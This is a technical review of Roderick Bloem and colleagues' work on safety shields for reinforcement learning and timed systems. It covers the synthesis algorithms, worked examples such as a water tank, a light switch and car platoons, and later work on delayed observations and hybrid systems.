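# Roderick Bloem's work on shields for timed systems and shields built from learned environment models

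## What a shield is and what the first shields assumed, 2015 to 2020

A shield runs alongside a controller or a learning agent and keeps it from breaking a formal safety rule, called the specification. An algorithm computes the shield from the specification, with a proof that the shielded system never breaks the rule as long as the assumptions behind the computation hold.

Roderick Bloem of Graz University of Technology co-authored the 2015 paper that proposed shields and the 2017 paper that applied them to learning agents. Bloem and co-authors then addressed two limits of those early designs, with shields for rules about real-valued time in 2020 and shields built from a learned model of the environment in 2022.

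### Shields for hardware

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wrote *Shield Synthesis* with hardware circuits in mind. A hardware design may be too complex to verify in full, or may contain bought-in parts whose source code nobody can inspect, but a few of its properties must still hold with certainty. They proposed leaving the design unchanged and attaching a small circuit to its output.

Their example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. The real controller may also respond to car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the time of day, but the shield needs only these rules. It lets the controller's output through unless it would break a rule, in which case the shield substitutes a legal output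 in the same time step.

Bloem and colleagues require correctness and minimum interference, the latter because the design presumably does useful things that the rules do not cover. After an error, the shield may deviate from the design for at most k consecutive steps. If another error occurs within that window, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its deviation from the design. For the traffic light, their tool produced a shield with k = 1 in a fraction of a second.

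In this construction, the rules are about the traffic lights, which the shield sets, so the algorithm can allow for every possible input and needs no model of the traffic. A model becomes necessary when a rule concerns something the controller influences only indirectly, such as the water level in a tank.

### Shields for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a numerical reward. Over many episodes it adjusts its policy, the mapping from situations to actions, to collect as much reward as it can.

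The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the possible next states. Those probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its current state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid. If the drone flies north from a certain cell, it reaches the next cell north with probability p, and the wind pushes it diagonally into a building with probability 1 − p.

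An agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them cause harm. Penalties for accidents help only after the accidents have happened, and Könighofer and colleagues note that even a trained agent that always takes the best actions it knows has no guarantee of safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) therefore adds a shield to the learning loop. A longer version from 2017, with the same title, describes two places where the shield can go.

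At every step, a pre-shield gives the agent a list of the actions that are currently safe, and the agent chooses from it. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it with a safe one if necessary. The pre-shield leaves the final choice to the learning algorithm, but the algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several popular algorithms can. The post-shield works with nearly any agent, including a policy that no longer learns.

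When a post-shield replaces the agent's action with another, it is unclear which action earned the reward, and this can confuse learning. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the rejected action or crediting it with the reward that followed. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, since the final policy may still contain unsafe choices. They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. In a 15-by-9 grid world with a moving obstacle, only the agent that ranked three actions and was not punished for rejected ones found the best path, while the other shielded agents they compared settled on worse routes.

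### Computing the shield

The same computation produces both kinds of shield. It first turns the rule into an automaton, a finite state machine that reads events step by step and enters an error state as soon as the rule is broken. This works for safety rules, whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. A second automaton, the abstraction, describes which observations can follow which actions in the environment. It leaves out probabilities and anything irrelevant to safety.

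Combining the two automata gives a safety game in which each state pairs a state of the rule with a state of the environment. In each round, the environment produces any observation that the abstraction allows, and the system responds with an action. The system wins if play never reaches an error.

To solve the game, take W₀ to be all the states that are not errors, and then delete repeatedly:

Wₙ₊₁ = { g in Wₙ : for every observation l there is an action a with δ(g, l, a) in Wₙ }

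Here δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows g after observation l and action a. The procedure deletes a state if the environment can produce an observation for which no action is safe. Each deletion may leave other states without a safe action, so the procedure repeats until it finds no more states to delete. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does. The running time is linear in the size of the game graph.

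After that, the shield does little more than look up whether an action is safe, meaning that it leads to a state in the winning region. A pre-shield outputs all safe actions, while a post-shield passes the agent's action if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with a safe one.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and when the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's job is to save energy, but it isn't told how energy use depends on the water level.

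The valve rule needs an automaton with six states: "closed and free to switch", "open and free to switch", and two waiting states on the way to each. The abstraction divides the water level into one hundred one-litre bands. An open valve can leave the level in its band or raise it by one or two bands, and a closed valve can leave it or lower it by one. The resulting game has 602 states: 600 combinations of automaton state and band, an error state, and one other special state.

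The deletions near the bottom of the tank run as follows.

- Suppose the last reading was between 1 and 2 litres and the valve has been closed for two steps. If the next reading is below 1 litre, which the rule automaton already treats as an error, no action helps. This state goes.
- Suppose the last reading was between 2 and 3 litres and the valve has been closed for one step. Opening it now breaks the three-second rule. Keeping it closed may lead to the state just deleted. This state goes too.
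- Suppose the last reading was between 3 and 4 litres and the valve has been open long enough to switch. Closing it may lead to the second deleted state, but leaving it open is fine. So the state survives, and the shield blocks the action "close".

The level might hold steady after the valve closes, which would be harmless, but the shield still blocks the action because the abstraction does not rule out the bad case.

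When the tank runs low, the finished shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, and it forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Both thresholds follow from the three-step wait, and no human had to work them out. Three steps with the valve closed can drain 3 litres, taking the level from 4 to 1. Three steps with the valve open and no outflow can add 6 litres, taking the level from 93 to 99, the highest that the rule automaton accepts.

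Alshiekh and colleagues computed this shield in under a second. Agents found an optimal policy with or without it, but the shielded agents found one much sooner. In a driving simulation, the shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. On the Atari game Seaquest, which appears only in the longer version of the paper, the shield prevented violations but made no difference to learning.

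The learning curves are more informative than the absence of collisions. In the grid worlds, the abstraction matched the simulator exactly, so the proof already ruled out collisions, and observing none mostly confirms that the code works. The experiments did not test how a shield performs when the abstraction is wrong.

### Two assumptions

The tank shield assumes that time passes in fixed steps. Its specification contains no clock. The rule that a newly closed valve stays closed reads

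G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

where G means "always" and X means "at the next step". In words: if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. Three seconds become three steps only because the designers let one step stand for one second, and the waiting states of the automaton do the counting.

Counting time in one-second steps works for a slow tank, but systems that need finer timing require much larger automata. With steps of a tenth of a second, the same rule would need thirty steps instead of three, and the valve automaton would grow from six states to sixty. The bands for the water level would also have to shrink, or the worst case would become far too pessimistic. Even then, the shield could not control what happens between two steps. The 2020 work builds on timed automata, which are state machines with real-valued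 clocks and so avoid counting steps.

The other assumption is that somebody supplies a correct model of the safety-relevant part of the environment. A model is correct in this sense if it includes every behaviour that actually occurs. It may be a crude abstraction that also allows behaviour that never occurs, although the shield will then block some safe actions. If the valve actually let in up to 2.5 litres a second instead of the modelled 2, the shield would still permit opening it at 93 litres, the three-second rule would then hold it open, and the tank could reach 100.5 litres and overflow.

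If the environment does something that the abstraction ruled out, the 602-state game moves to the special state and counts this as a win for the system. This is mathematically reasonable, since a shield can't be designed for behaviour that its model excludes, but it means that the proof's guarantee doesn't hold when the model is wrong.

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because, if the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, something has to specify how. That seems right, but it leaves open where the model should come from. Probabilistic shields, which Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, limit risk instead of guarding against the worst case. Computing that risk requires an MDP with its probabilities specified, so these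 shields need, if anything, a more detailed model.

Bloem and his co-authors still make this point as strongly. In their 2025 overview, Könighofer and colleagues write that, given a worst-case model, a shielded agent never violates the specification during or after training, and often learns from fewer samples. But these guarantees are "always relative to the world model". A shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision", they write, but it cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. Their basic account still assumes finitely many states and discrete time, and treats continuous systems as an extension. The first open question they list is how to obtain a reliable world model.

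Software has since made shields much easier to use, but it has not removed that requirement. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes a shield and attaches it to a standard training loop in a few lines of code. The paper pairs the library with MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles and hostile pursuers. For these worlds, a single call generates the model from the simulator's own definition of the environment, so the model and the simulator agree by construction.

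That spares the user the work of modelling, but only because someone has already written down the environment's rules in order to simulate it. For an environment outside the collection, the user still has to write the model and a function that maps each observation to one of the model's states. Pranger and Könighofer write that building faithful models "remains a formidable challenge".

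## Shields for rules about real time, 2020

In *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), Bloem, Jensen and colleagues compute shields from rules that refer to real-valued time. They give separate algorithms for a basic post-shield, a post-shield that hands control back after an error, and a pre-shield.

The paper came out as a preprint in June 2020 and does not seem to have appeared in a journal or conference volume. Co-author Bettina Könighofer's staff page at Graz University of Technology lists it only as an e-print. *Shield Synthesis for Reinforcement Learning*, an overview by Könighofer, Bloem, Jansen and Lorber, summarized the method in a conference volume that October.

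### Why counting steps falls short

The paper's running example is a light switch. The light must stay on for 1 to 5 time units each time it comes on, and must come on again within 3 time units of going off.

Suppose a shield checks the switch once per time unit. If the light goes on at 0.9 and off at 1.1, the shield registers "on" at step 1 and "off" at step 2. A gap of one step appears to satisfy the rule, but the light was on for only 0.2 units. If the designers required two steps instead, the shield would also reject a light that goes on at 0.1 and off at 1.2, which the rule allows.

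Shorter steps reduce this error but don't remove it, and they enlarge the automaton, as with the valve rule. With several counters, the numbers of possible values multiply, so three independent 5-unit counters with steps of 0.01 have about 125 million combinations. In *Supervisory Control Synthesis of Timed Automata Using Forcible Events*, Rashidinejad, Reniers and Fabian (2021) compute controllers directly on the clocks because, they write, translating real-valued time into a finite automaton makes the number of states explode in many applications.

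A step-based shield also can't act between steps. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cruise control that issues one command per second. Its safety model lets the car accelerate only while it is more than 100 metres behind the car in front. The gap is 101 metres at second 5 and falls below 100 at about 5.22 seconds, when no command is due. The paper's enforcer inserts a "cruise" command then. A step-based enforcer would have to act at second 5, before the model requires it, or at second 6, which is too late.

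### Timed automata, monitors and games

A timed automaton has discrete states, called locations, and clocks that all advance at the same rate. Each edge between locations has an action, a guard (a condition on the clocks that must hold for the automaton to take the edge) and a list of clocks to reset to zero. A location can have an invariant, a condition on the clocks that must hold while the automaton stays there.

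The light switch needs two locations and one clock x, which measures the time since the last switch:

- ON has the invariant x ≤ 5. Its edge "off" has the guard x ≥ 1, resets x and leads to OFF.
- OFF has the invariant x ≤ 3. Its edge "on" resets x and leads to ON.

A state of the automaton is a pair (ℓ, ν), where ℓ is the location and ν gives the value of every clock. The state can change through a delay or an action. A delay of length δ adds δ to every clock, as long as the invariant still holds. An action follows an edge whose guard holds and resets the clocks listed on that edge.

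There are infinitely many such states, so an algorithm can't go through them one by one as it did for the water tank. Instead, it works with zones, each of which is the set of all clock values that satisfy some inequalities, such as 1 ≤ x ≤ 5. For the light switch, a few zones cover all the states, however finely one measures time.

The shield computation starts from a monitor, which Bloem and colleagues call mSpec. The monitor follows a system's outputs and enters an error location, ERR, when the system breaks the specification. For the light switch, it goes to ERR if "off" arrives while x is below 1. It must also go there if the light stays on past 5 or off past 3, because a delay can break the specification too.

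A system *refines* a specification if it accepts every input that the specification accepts and produces only outputs and delays that the specification permits. For deterministic specifications, this holds exactly when the system and the monitor, running side by side, can never reach the location ERR, so refinement can be checked as a reachability problem.

To turn this into a game, the designers divide the outputs into controllable ones, which the shield chooses, and uncontrollable ones, which it must accept. The untimed safety games used for earlier shields proceed in rounds, but in a timed game either side can act at any moment or wait. A strategy therefore assigns to each state a set of permitted moves, which may include waiting. The winning region is again the set of states from which the shield can avoid the error whatever the other side does.

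### The post-shield

Bloem and colleagues obtain a timed post-shield from a game with three components running in parallel:

G = mSpec | mSpec' | Ctr

The first, mSpec, monitors the system's outputs. The second, mSpec', is a copy of mSpec with every output primed (on', off'), and it monitors the shield's outputs. The third, Ctr, produces the primed outputs and is the only one of the three that makes controllable moves.

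The designers then put a query to Uppaal Tiga, a tool that solves timed games:

control: A□ ¬mSpec'.ERR

Here "control" means "find a strategy", A means "on every possible run" and □ means "at all times". The strategy must choose the primed outputs so that mSpec' never enters its error location. The query allows mSpec to enter its error location, since the system may well make mistakes. The game contains no model of the system. It treats the system's outputs as uncontrollable moves that can come at any time, so a winning strategy works for every system.

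A shield that only had to be safe could ignore the system and blink the light on its own schedule. Ctr prevents this by limiting the shield to three kinds of action.

*Before a fault*, Ctr can only copy. When the system sends "off", the shield sends off' in the same instant.

When the system produces an output that would leave the winning region, the variable error switches from 0 to 1. After this fault, Ctr can send any output at any time, except for choices the strategy rules out because they would break the specification.

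Ctr can act *at the last chance*, before the system has made a mistake. This happens in states where any further delay, however short, would take the system out of the winning region. For the light switch, these states are ON with x = 5 and OFF with x = 3. Rashidinejad and colleagues give their controllers a similar ability through "forcible" events, which can pre-empt the passage of time.

The finished shield is the game restricted to the moves of the winning strategy. If it allows several safe outputs in a state, the implementation can pick any of them.

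Bloem and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first is correctness, which means that any timed system combined with its shield refines the specification. This holds because the strategy removes every transition out of the winning region. The second is no unnecessary deviation, which means that the shield leaves the outputs unchanged if every action in a run is correct and the run never reaches a last-chance state. This holds because Ctr allows no other option before a fault.

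### An early "off" and a missing "off"

Suppose the system switches the light on at time 0. The shield copies this, and the clocks of both monitors start from zero.

If the system sends "off" at 0.6, mSpec registers an error, since x is below 1. The shield blocks the signal, so the light stays on and mSpec' stays in ON with its clock at 0.6. Ctr may now choose freely, but off' would send mSpec' to ERR, so the strategy allows only waiting. The shield can send off' from time 1 and must do so by time 5. It must then send on' within 3 time units, and so on. The first algorithm does not guarantee when, or whether, the system gets control back.

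Now suppose the system sends no "off". Nothing happens until x reaches 5. At that instant the system has broken no rule and might still send "off" in time. But if the shield waits any longer and the signal does not come, the light will have been on too long, so the shield may send off' itself.

This explains why the second guarantee leaves out runs that reach a last-chance state. A system that always switches off at exactly 5 is correct, but the shield may send "off" before the system does. This makes no difference for the light switch, because "off" is the only legal output at that point. If a rule allows several outputs at the deadline, the shield might pick a different one than the system was about to send.

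The guarantee also depends on the shield reacting in zero time. A real device needs a moment to detect that x has reached 5 and respond, so a designer would have to set the limit slightly below the true one.

### Handing control back

A shield that kept control of a complex system after a single error would block the system's other useful work. The second algorithm therefore guarantees recovery, meaning that after an error the shield eventually goes back to only copying the system's output. A stronger version sets a limit T on how long this takes.

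The difficulty is that the shield has access only to the system's outputs. After the early "off" at 0.6, the system's internal state could be any of these:

- It has moved to OFF and reset its clock, as it would after a normal "off".
- The signal was a glitch, and the system is still in ON with its clock at 0.6.
- The glitch also reset the clock, so the system is in ON with its clock at 0.

If the shield started copying again immediately, its location or its measure of elapsed time might differ from the system's, and the system's next correct output could be wrong for the light.

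Bloem and colleagues handle this with fault models. Each has two copies of the specification, one for behaviour before the fault and one for behaviour after it, connected by a single error transition. The faults they consider can take the system to an arbitrary location or to the normal next one. They also consider faults that reset a clock wrongly, miss a planned reset or swap clock values, and combinations of all these faults. In their light switch example, an unexpected "off" in OFF resets the clock and leaves the location unchanged.

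After an error, the shield runs all the fault models alongside the system. It discards a model as soon as the system produces an output or a delay that the model does not allow. When all the remaining models are in the same location with the same clock values, and mSpec' is in that state too, the shield and the system are synchronised again.

In the example above, the shield keeps one fault model for each of the three possibilities. Suppose the system sends "on" at time 2, which is 1.4 units after the fault. A light that is already on can't legally go on again, so the shield discards both glitch models. The remaining model is now in ON with its clock at 0. If the shield has already sent off', say at time 1.2, it can send on' at the same time as the system sends "on". Then mSpec' is also in ON with its clock at 0, and the shield returns control to the system.

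Suppose instead that the system stays silent for 3.5 units after the fault and then sends "off". The shield has already discarded the first model, which required an "on" within 3 units. The clocks of the two glitch models are at 4.1 and 3.5, and both models permit "off". Both go to OFF and reset their clocks, so they are now in the same state. The light has been on for 4.1 units, so the shield can copy the signal, which puts mSpec' in that state too. The shield then returns control to the system, even though it never determined which of the two faults had happened.

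The query for this shield extends the earlier one:

control: A□ ¬mSpec'.ERR ∧ mSpec.ERR leadsto (∀i. [mSpecᶠⁱ.ERR ∨ (mSpecᶠⁱ.l = mSpec'.l ∧ mSpecᶠⁱ.x = mSpec'.x)])

The first part repeats the safety condition. The rest requires that a system error eventually leads to a state in which every fault model i is either in its own error location, and so ruled out, or in the same location l and with the same clock value x as mSpec'. The time-bounded version adds the limit T to "leadsto".

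The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The system must make a single transient error, behaving correctly before and after it, and one of the listed fault models must describe that error. If none does, the shield may discard every model. This satisfies the query as written, because every fault model is then in its error location, even though nothing shows that the shield and the system agree. The shielded output remains safe, because the first part of the query does not depend on the fault models, but recovery is no longer guaranteed.

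Covering every fault in a category requires exponentially many fault models in the worst case, and the state space and computing time grow accordingly. With ten clocks, for example, a fault might wrongly reset any of 1,023 non-empty sets of clocks, or rearrange the clocks' values in any of more than 3.6 million ways. Bloem and colleagues accept that recovery may be infeasible for large specifications.

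For some specifications, no such shield exists. The shield worked in the two traces above because every switch resets x, which gives the shield and the system a common starting point. If a fault alters a clock that the system never resets, the difference is permanent.

### The pre-shield

The third algorithm builds a pre-shield, which only lists safe actions and doesn't correct outputs, so it needs no second monitor. The game is mSpec | Ctr, where Ctr has a single location and can send any output at any time. The query requires that mSpec never enter ERR. The resulting list contains all the safe actions and no others.

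Unlike the list in an untimed pre-shield, this list can change just because time passes, and it includes waiting as an action that the shield must allow or forbid. In the light switch example, the system must wait until the light has been on for 1 time unit. Between 1 and 5 units, it may wait or send "off", and at 5 it must send "off".

With more than one clock, the shield works out the list from the zones ahead. Bloem and colleagues give an example with two clocks, x and y, and two actions, a and b. Action a is possible when 1 < x < 5 and 2 < y < 5, and action b when 4 < x < 8 and 3 < y < 6. Both clocks start at 1 and advance together, so x and y stay equal, and the state passes through five zones.

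| Time since start | Value of x and y | Actions on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | none |
| 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 | a |
| 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | a, b |
| 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | b |
| from 5 | from 6 | none |

Action a appears when y passes 2 and disappears at 5. Action b appears when x passes 4 and disappears when y reaches 6.

Within a zone, the shield adds "wait" to the list. At the end of a zone, it checks whether any action is available in a later zone. If so, it sends the list for the next zone. If not, it sends the current list again without "wait", and the system must act at once. In the example, this happens at the end of the fourth zone. Neither action is possible after that, so the system has to take b.

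The strict inequalities cause a small difficulty. Action b requires y to be less than 6, and there is no last moment before 6 at which to withdraw "wait", so an implementation has to pick a cut-off slightly before 6. The light switch avoids the problem because "off" is still legal at exactly 5.

### Earlier enforcement of timed rules

Researchers had been enforcing timed rules for years before timed shields were introduced, and called this runtime enforcement. Falcone and Pinisetty (2019), in *On the Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties*, distinguish it from runtime verification because an enforcer modifies a run rather than only observing it.

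In *Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties Revisited*, Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues (2014) describe an enforcer that can only delay events, not create or drop them. They assume that a delay does not affect what the sender does next. One of their rules requires at least 5 time units between two requests to a server. If requests arrive at times 4 and 5, the enforcer passes on the first at once and holds the second until time 9.

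Later versions relaxed parts of this. *Runtime Enforcement of Regular Timed Properties by Suppressing and Delaying Events* (Falcone, Jéron and colleagues, 2016) lets the enforcer drop an event when no delay would help. *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events* (Renard, Falcone and colleagues) allows for events that the enforcer must let through immediately, such as urgent messages, and has it plan for all possible sequences of them. The tool *GREP* (2017) used game theory to compute such enforcers, so games on timed automata were not new to the field in 2020.

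A delaying enforcer handles the early "off" well by holding the signal from 0.6 until 1. It can't correct the missing "off" because there is no event to delay, but a timed post-shield can produce the signal itself. This matters for reactive systems, which have to keep responding to their environment and often can't wait. Sarwar and colleagues also consider enforcers that buffer and delay unsuitable for such systems. They write that frameworks with instantaneous editing exist only for untimed and discrete-time rules, which overlooks the 2020 post-shield.

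Shields enforce only safety rules, while the older enforcers of Pinisetty and colleagues handle every property that a timed automaton can express, including transactions such as "every grant must be followed by a release within 15 to 20 time units". Their enforcer holds back the grant until the release has arrived, then sends both with the required spacing. A shield cannot do this because it must decide on each output as it comes.

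## The car-platoon test and later work on continuous systems, 2020 to 2025

The 2020 paper on timed shields contains one experiment, in which Bloem and colleagues simulated platoons of 2 to 10 cars. A learning agent drives every car except the leader. The top speed is 20 m/s, and at each time unit a car can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s², or keep its speed. The agent's task is to keep the gaps between cars small, but every gap must stay between 5 and 200 metres.

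### The platoon experiment

A single neural network receives all the gaps and speeds and picks an acceleration for each follower. With nine followers, it has 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations to choose from. In each time unit it earns a reward between 0 and 1, higher for smaller gaps, or −1 if any gap is outside the permitted range. A training episode starts from random safe positions and speeds and lasts 2,000 time units, unless a gap leaves the range earlier. The leader picks its accelerations at random, with equal probability.

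Bloem and colleagues compared agents with no shield, agents shielded only after training, and agents shielded during both training and execution. They used the basic timed post-shield, which does not guarantee recovery.

| Cars | Crashes, no shield | Average run time, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield in execution only | Reward, shield in training and execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
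| 2 | 703 | 1,133 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,989 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 2,000 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 1,908 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 544 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

No run with a shield ended in a crash.

The paper gives the number of simulations as 1,000 in the text and 10,000 in the table's caption, but only 1,000 fits the run times. If 703 of 10,000 two-car runs had crashed, the other 9,297 would have lasted the full 2,000 time units, and the average would have been at least 1,859. The table gives an average of 1,133, which 1,000 runs would produce if the crashes came after about 767 time units on average. So the unshielded agent crashed in 70% of runs with two cars and in 98% with ten.

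Crashes do not rise steadily with the number of cars. Bloem and colleagues explain that training reached only a local optimum for each platoon size, so the controllers differ in quality. The table is therefore weak evidence about how platoon length affects risk.

During training, the unshielded agents earned considerably more reward than the shielded ones, because a shield must allow for an emergency stop by the leader, which random driving hardly ever produces. Suppose that cars can't reverse, that leader and follower are both at 20 m/s, and that the follower keeps its speed for one time unit while the leader starts to brake. If both then brake to a standstill, the follower travels 120 metres and the leader 100. The shield can allow this only if the initial gap is more than 25 metres. But to stop from full speed, the leader has to pick "brake" ten times in a row, which has a probability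 of 1 in 59,049, so an unshielded agent can drive much closer and rarely be penalised.

The two-car row shows the same pattern after training. The unshielded agent earned about 0.66 per time unit while its runs lasted, compared with 0.46 for the agent that got a shield after training. The unshielded agent's total was lower only because crashes kept ending its runs early.

The experiment is limited as a test of timed shields in particular. The cars change their accelerations only at whole time units, so a shield that counts steps might have worked just as well, and Bloem and colleagues did not include one for comparison.

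They also mention only in passing that they used local shields, one for each car. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, returned to a ten-car platoon with the same three accelerations and found that no shield exists for a middle car alone. That car can't stop the car behind from hitting it, and in their model a collision leaves both cars standing and out of control, so the middle car can no longer keep a safe distance from the car in front.

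They let each car's shield assume that the car behind will not hit it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The rearmost car needs no such assumption, so the argument isn't circular. Computing one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine followers could use it. They also tried to compute a single shield for just three cars together, but gave up after 12 hours with less than 3% of the work done.

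### Shielding during or after training

In every row of the 2020 table, agents that got a shield only after training earned higher rewards than agents that had one throughout. The shield's conservative restrictions can't explain the difference, since both groups had a shield when the rewards were measured. Bloem and colleagues offer no explanation and call for more experiments. They also don't report how often the shields intervened, so it is unclear how much of the driving the agents did themselves.

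A group at Aalborg University later found the opposite in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023). Peter Gjøl Jensen, Kim Guldstrand Larsen and Florian Lorber co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 paper. Alshiekh and colleagues and the 2020 paper use "pre-shield" and "post-shield" for the shield's position, but the 2023 paper uses the terms for when the shield is added. Pre-shielding means that the shield is active from the start of training, and post-shielding means adding it to a trained agent. By that definition, the last column of the platoon table is pre-shielding, even though the shield sits after the agent.

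Brorholt and colleagues tested five simulated systems: a random walk against the clock, a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion, a car following another car, a voltage converter and an oil pump. They trained agents without a shield, using penalties of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for safety violations. They then tested these agents with and without a shield, and compared them with agents trained under a shield. They repeated each experiment ten times and evaluated every agent on 1,000 runs.

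The agents trained under a shield did better than those that got one afterwards. In the car-following task, their average cost was 6,912, compared with 11,371 for agents that got a shield after 12,000 training episodes (lower is better). Brorholt and colleagues tried to improve the second group's results by changing how the shield chooses among safe actions. The best variant, which chose the action with the lowest expected cost, only lowered the average to 10,768.

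The bouncing ball helps explain the difference. In *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, the master's thesis that preceded the paper, Brorholt (2022) counted how many swings an agent needed to keep the ball bouncing for two minutes. Agents trained under a shield needed 37 to 38, and agents given one only after training needed 62 to 69. With the lowest penalty, agents trained without a shield learned never to swing, so the shield added later had to make every swing. It swung only when the ball would otherwise have been lost, which is often a poor moment to hit it. Agents trained with higher penalties did only slightly better. The shield overrode about 3% to 4% of their decisions, but these included most of the important ones.

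The platoon test may have given the opposite result because overriding actions during training confused the learner, as Alshiekh and colleagues had warned it could. But Brorholt also trained agents whose actions the shield replaced without telling them, and they learned well. Those agents had only two actions, so the replacement was always the other one, whereas a platoon shield may have several safe replacements.

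Another possible explanation is that one network had to control too many cars. When Brorholt and colleagues trained a single shielded policy for all nine followers in 2024, the policy barely improved on random driving under the shield, and more training did not help. Training the cars one after another reduced the average gap from about 80 metres to about 29. The number of cars might explain the results for longer platoons, but in the two-car case the agent controls only one follower, and training under a shield still did worse.

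On balance, the evidence favours training with the shield in place. The Aalborg result holds across five systems with repeated training, while the 2020 result comes from one system and controllers of uneven quality. Pranger and Könighofer also found in 2026 that shielded agents reached high rewards early in training, though they did not test adding a shield afterwards. The two-car result remains unexplained.

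### Late observations

The timed shields of 2020 assume that the shield always has up-to-date information, but in practice sensors and networks cause delays. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, including Bloem, compute shields that remain safe when observations arrive up to a known number of steps late.

With a delay of δ steps, the shield has access to the state from δ steps ago and the actions the agent has taken since, but not to what the environment has done in the meantime. It therefore allows an action only if that action is safe in every state the system could now be in.

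The algorithm first solves the ordinary safety game and then increases the delay one step at a time. A state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one, so the algorithm can remove it before the next round. This keeps the game manageable in practice, although the worst-case complexity still grows exponentially with the delay.

If several safe replacements are available, the shield compares the states each could lead to. One version ranks states higher if they are more steps away from danger, and another if they would stay safe under a longer delay. The two versions usually picked the same action, and the first takes less computation.

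Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the first version in the driving simulator CARLA, with a deliberately reckless driver and time steps of half a second. In one scenario, two cars approach a junction, and the shield controls only one of them. In the other, pedestrians near a crossing may move up to a metre per step in any direction. With a delay of three steps, a pedestrian could be three metres from the last observed position, so the shield brakes earlier. It prevented collisions in all the junction tests and violations in all the pedestrian tests. Computing the shields for a three-step delay took 167 seconds for the junction and 119 seconds for the crossing.

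Longer delays make a shield more intrusive. In a grid world where a robot collects treasure while avoiding a child, increasing the delay from zero to three steps reduced the robot's score from 42.5 to 26.8 and raised the shield's interventions from 91 to 122 per 2,000 steps.

The guarantee covers every delay up to the chosen limit, but only within the discrete model. In CARLA, where cars move continuously, rounding errors sometimes put the pedestrian game in states for which the shield listed no safe action. No violation followed, but the proof does not cover those cases. These shields also measure time in steps, so they do not extend the timed construction of 2020. Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest combining delays with timed games as future work.

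### Dynamics richer than clocks

Unlike clocks, a bouncing ball's height and speed do not change at one constant rate, and each bounce removes a random share of the speed. For systems like this, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes, computing exactly which states are reachable is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can do it for every such system.

The 2023 Aalborg paper therefore estimates reachability by simulation. It divides the state space into a grid of cells and simulates each action from evenly spaced points in each cell. If a simulation starting in cell C ends in cell D, the algorithm records that the action can lead from C to D. It then solves an ordinary safety game on the cells.

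In *UPPAAL COSHY*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) turned this method into an automatic tool within the Uppaal family, which also includes the timed-game solver used in 2020. The tool accepts differential equations, randomness, irregular intervals between decisions and calls to ordinary program code. It also merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions, so the shield can fit on a small device. For the bouncing ball, it computed a shield with 1,430,000 cells in 218 seconds and compressed it to 2,972 regions in another 53 seconds.

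Choosing better coordinates can shrink the grid much further. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, give the example of a point circling an obstacle. On a coarse square grid, every cell seems to lead to a collision because the cells cut across the circular path. If the grid uses angle and distance from the centre instead, the distance never changes, so the safe cells stay safe. For the bouncing ball, replacing height with mechanical energy let Coshy compute a shield of only 1,300 cells in 5 seconds.

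Because the algorithm relies on simulation, it does not prove that the shield is safe. It can miss a dangerous outcome that starts from a point between the samples or depends on a rare random event, and so allow an unsafe action. In the 2023 experiments, a bouncing-ball shield based on two sample points per dimension allowed an unsafe run, while Brorholt and colleagues found no unsafe runs in a million with four or more points. They used an agent that acted at random, because a trained agent might avoid danger by itself and never test the shield.

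One can keep the proof by calculating a set that is certain to contain every reachable state. Brorholt and colleagues did this for the bouncing ball with the tool JuliaReach. The calculation took 41 hours, compared with 19 minutes for simulation on the same grid.

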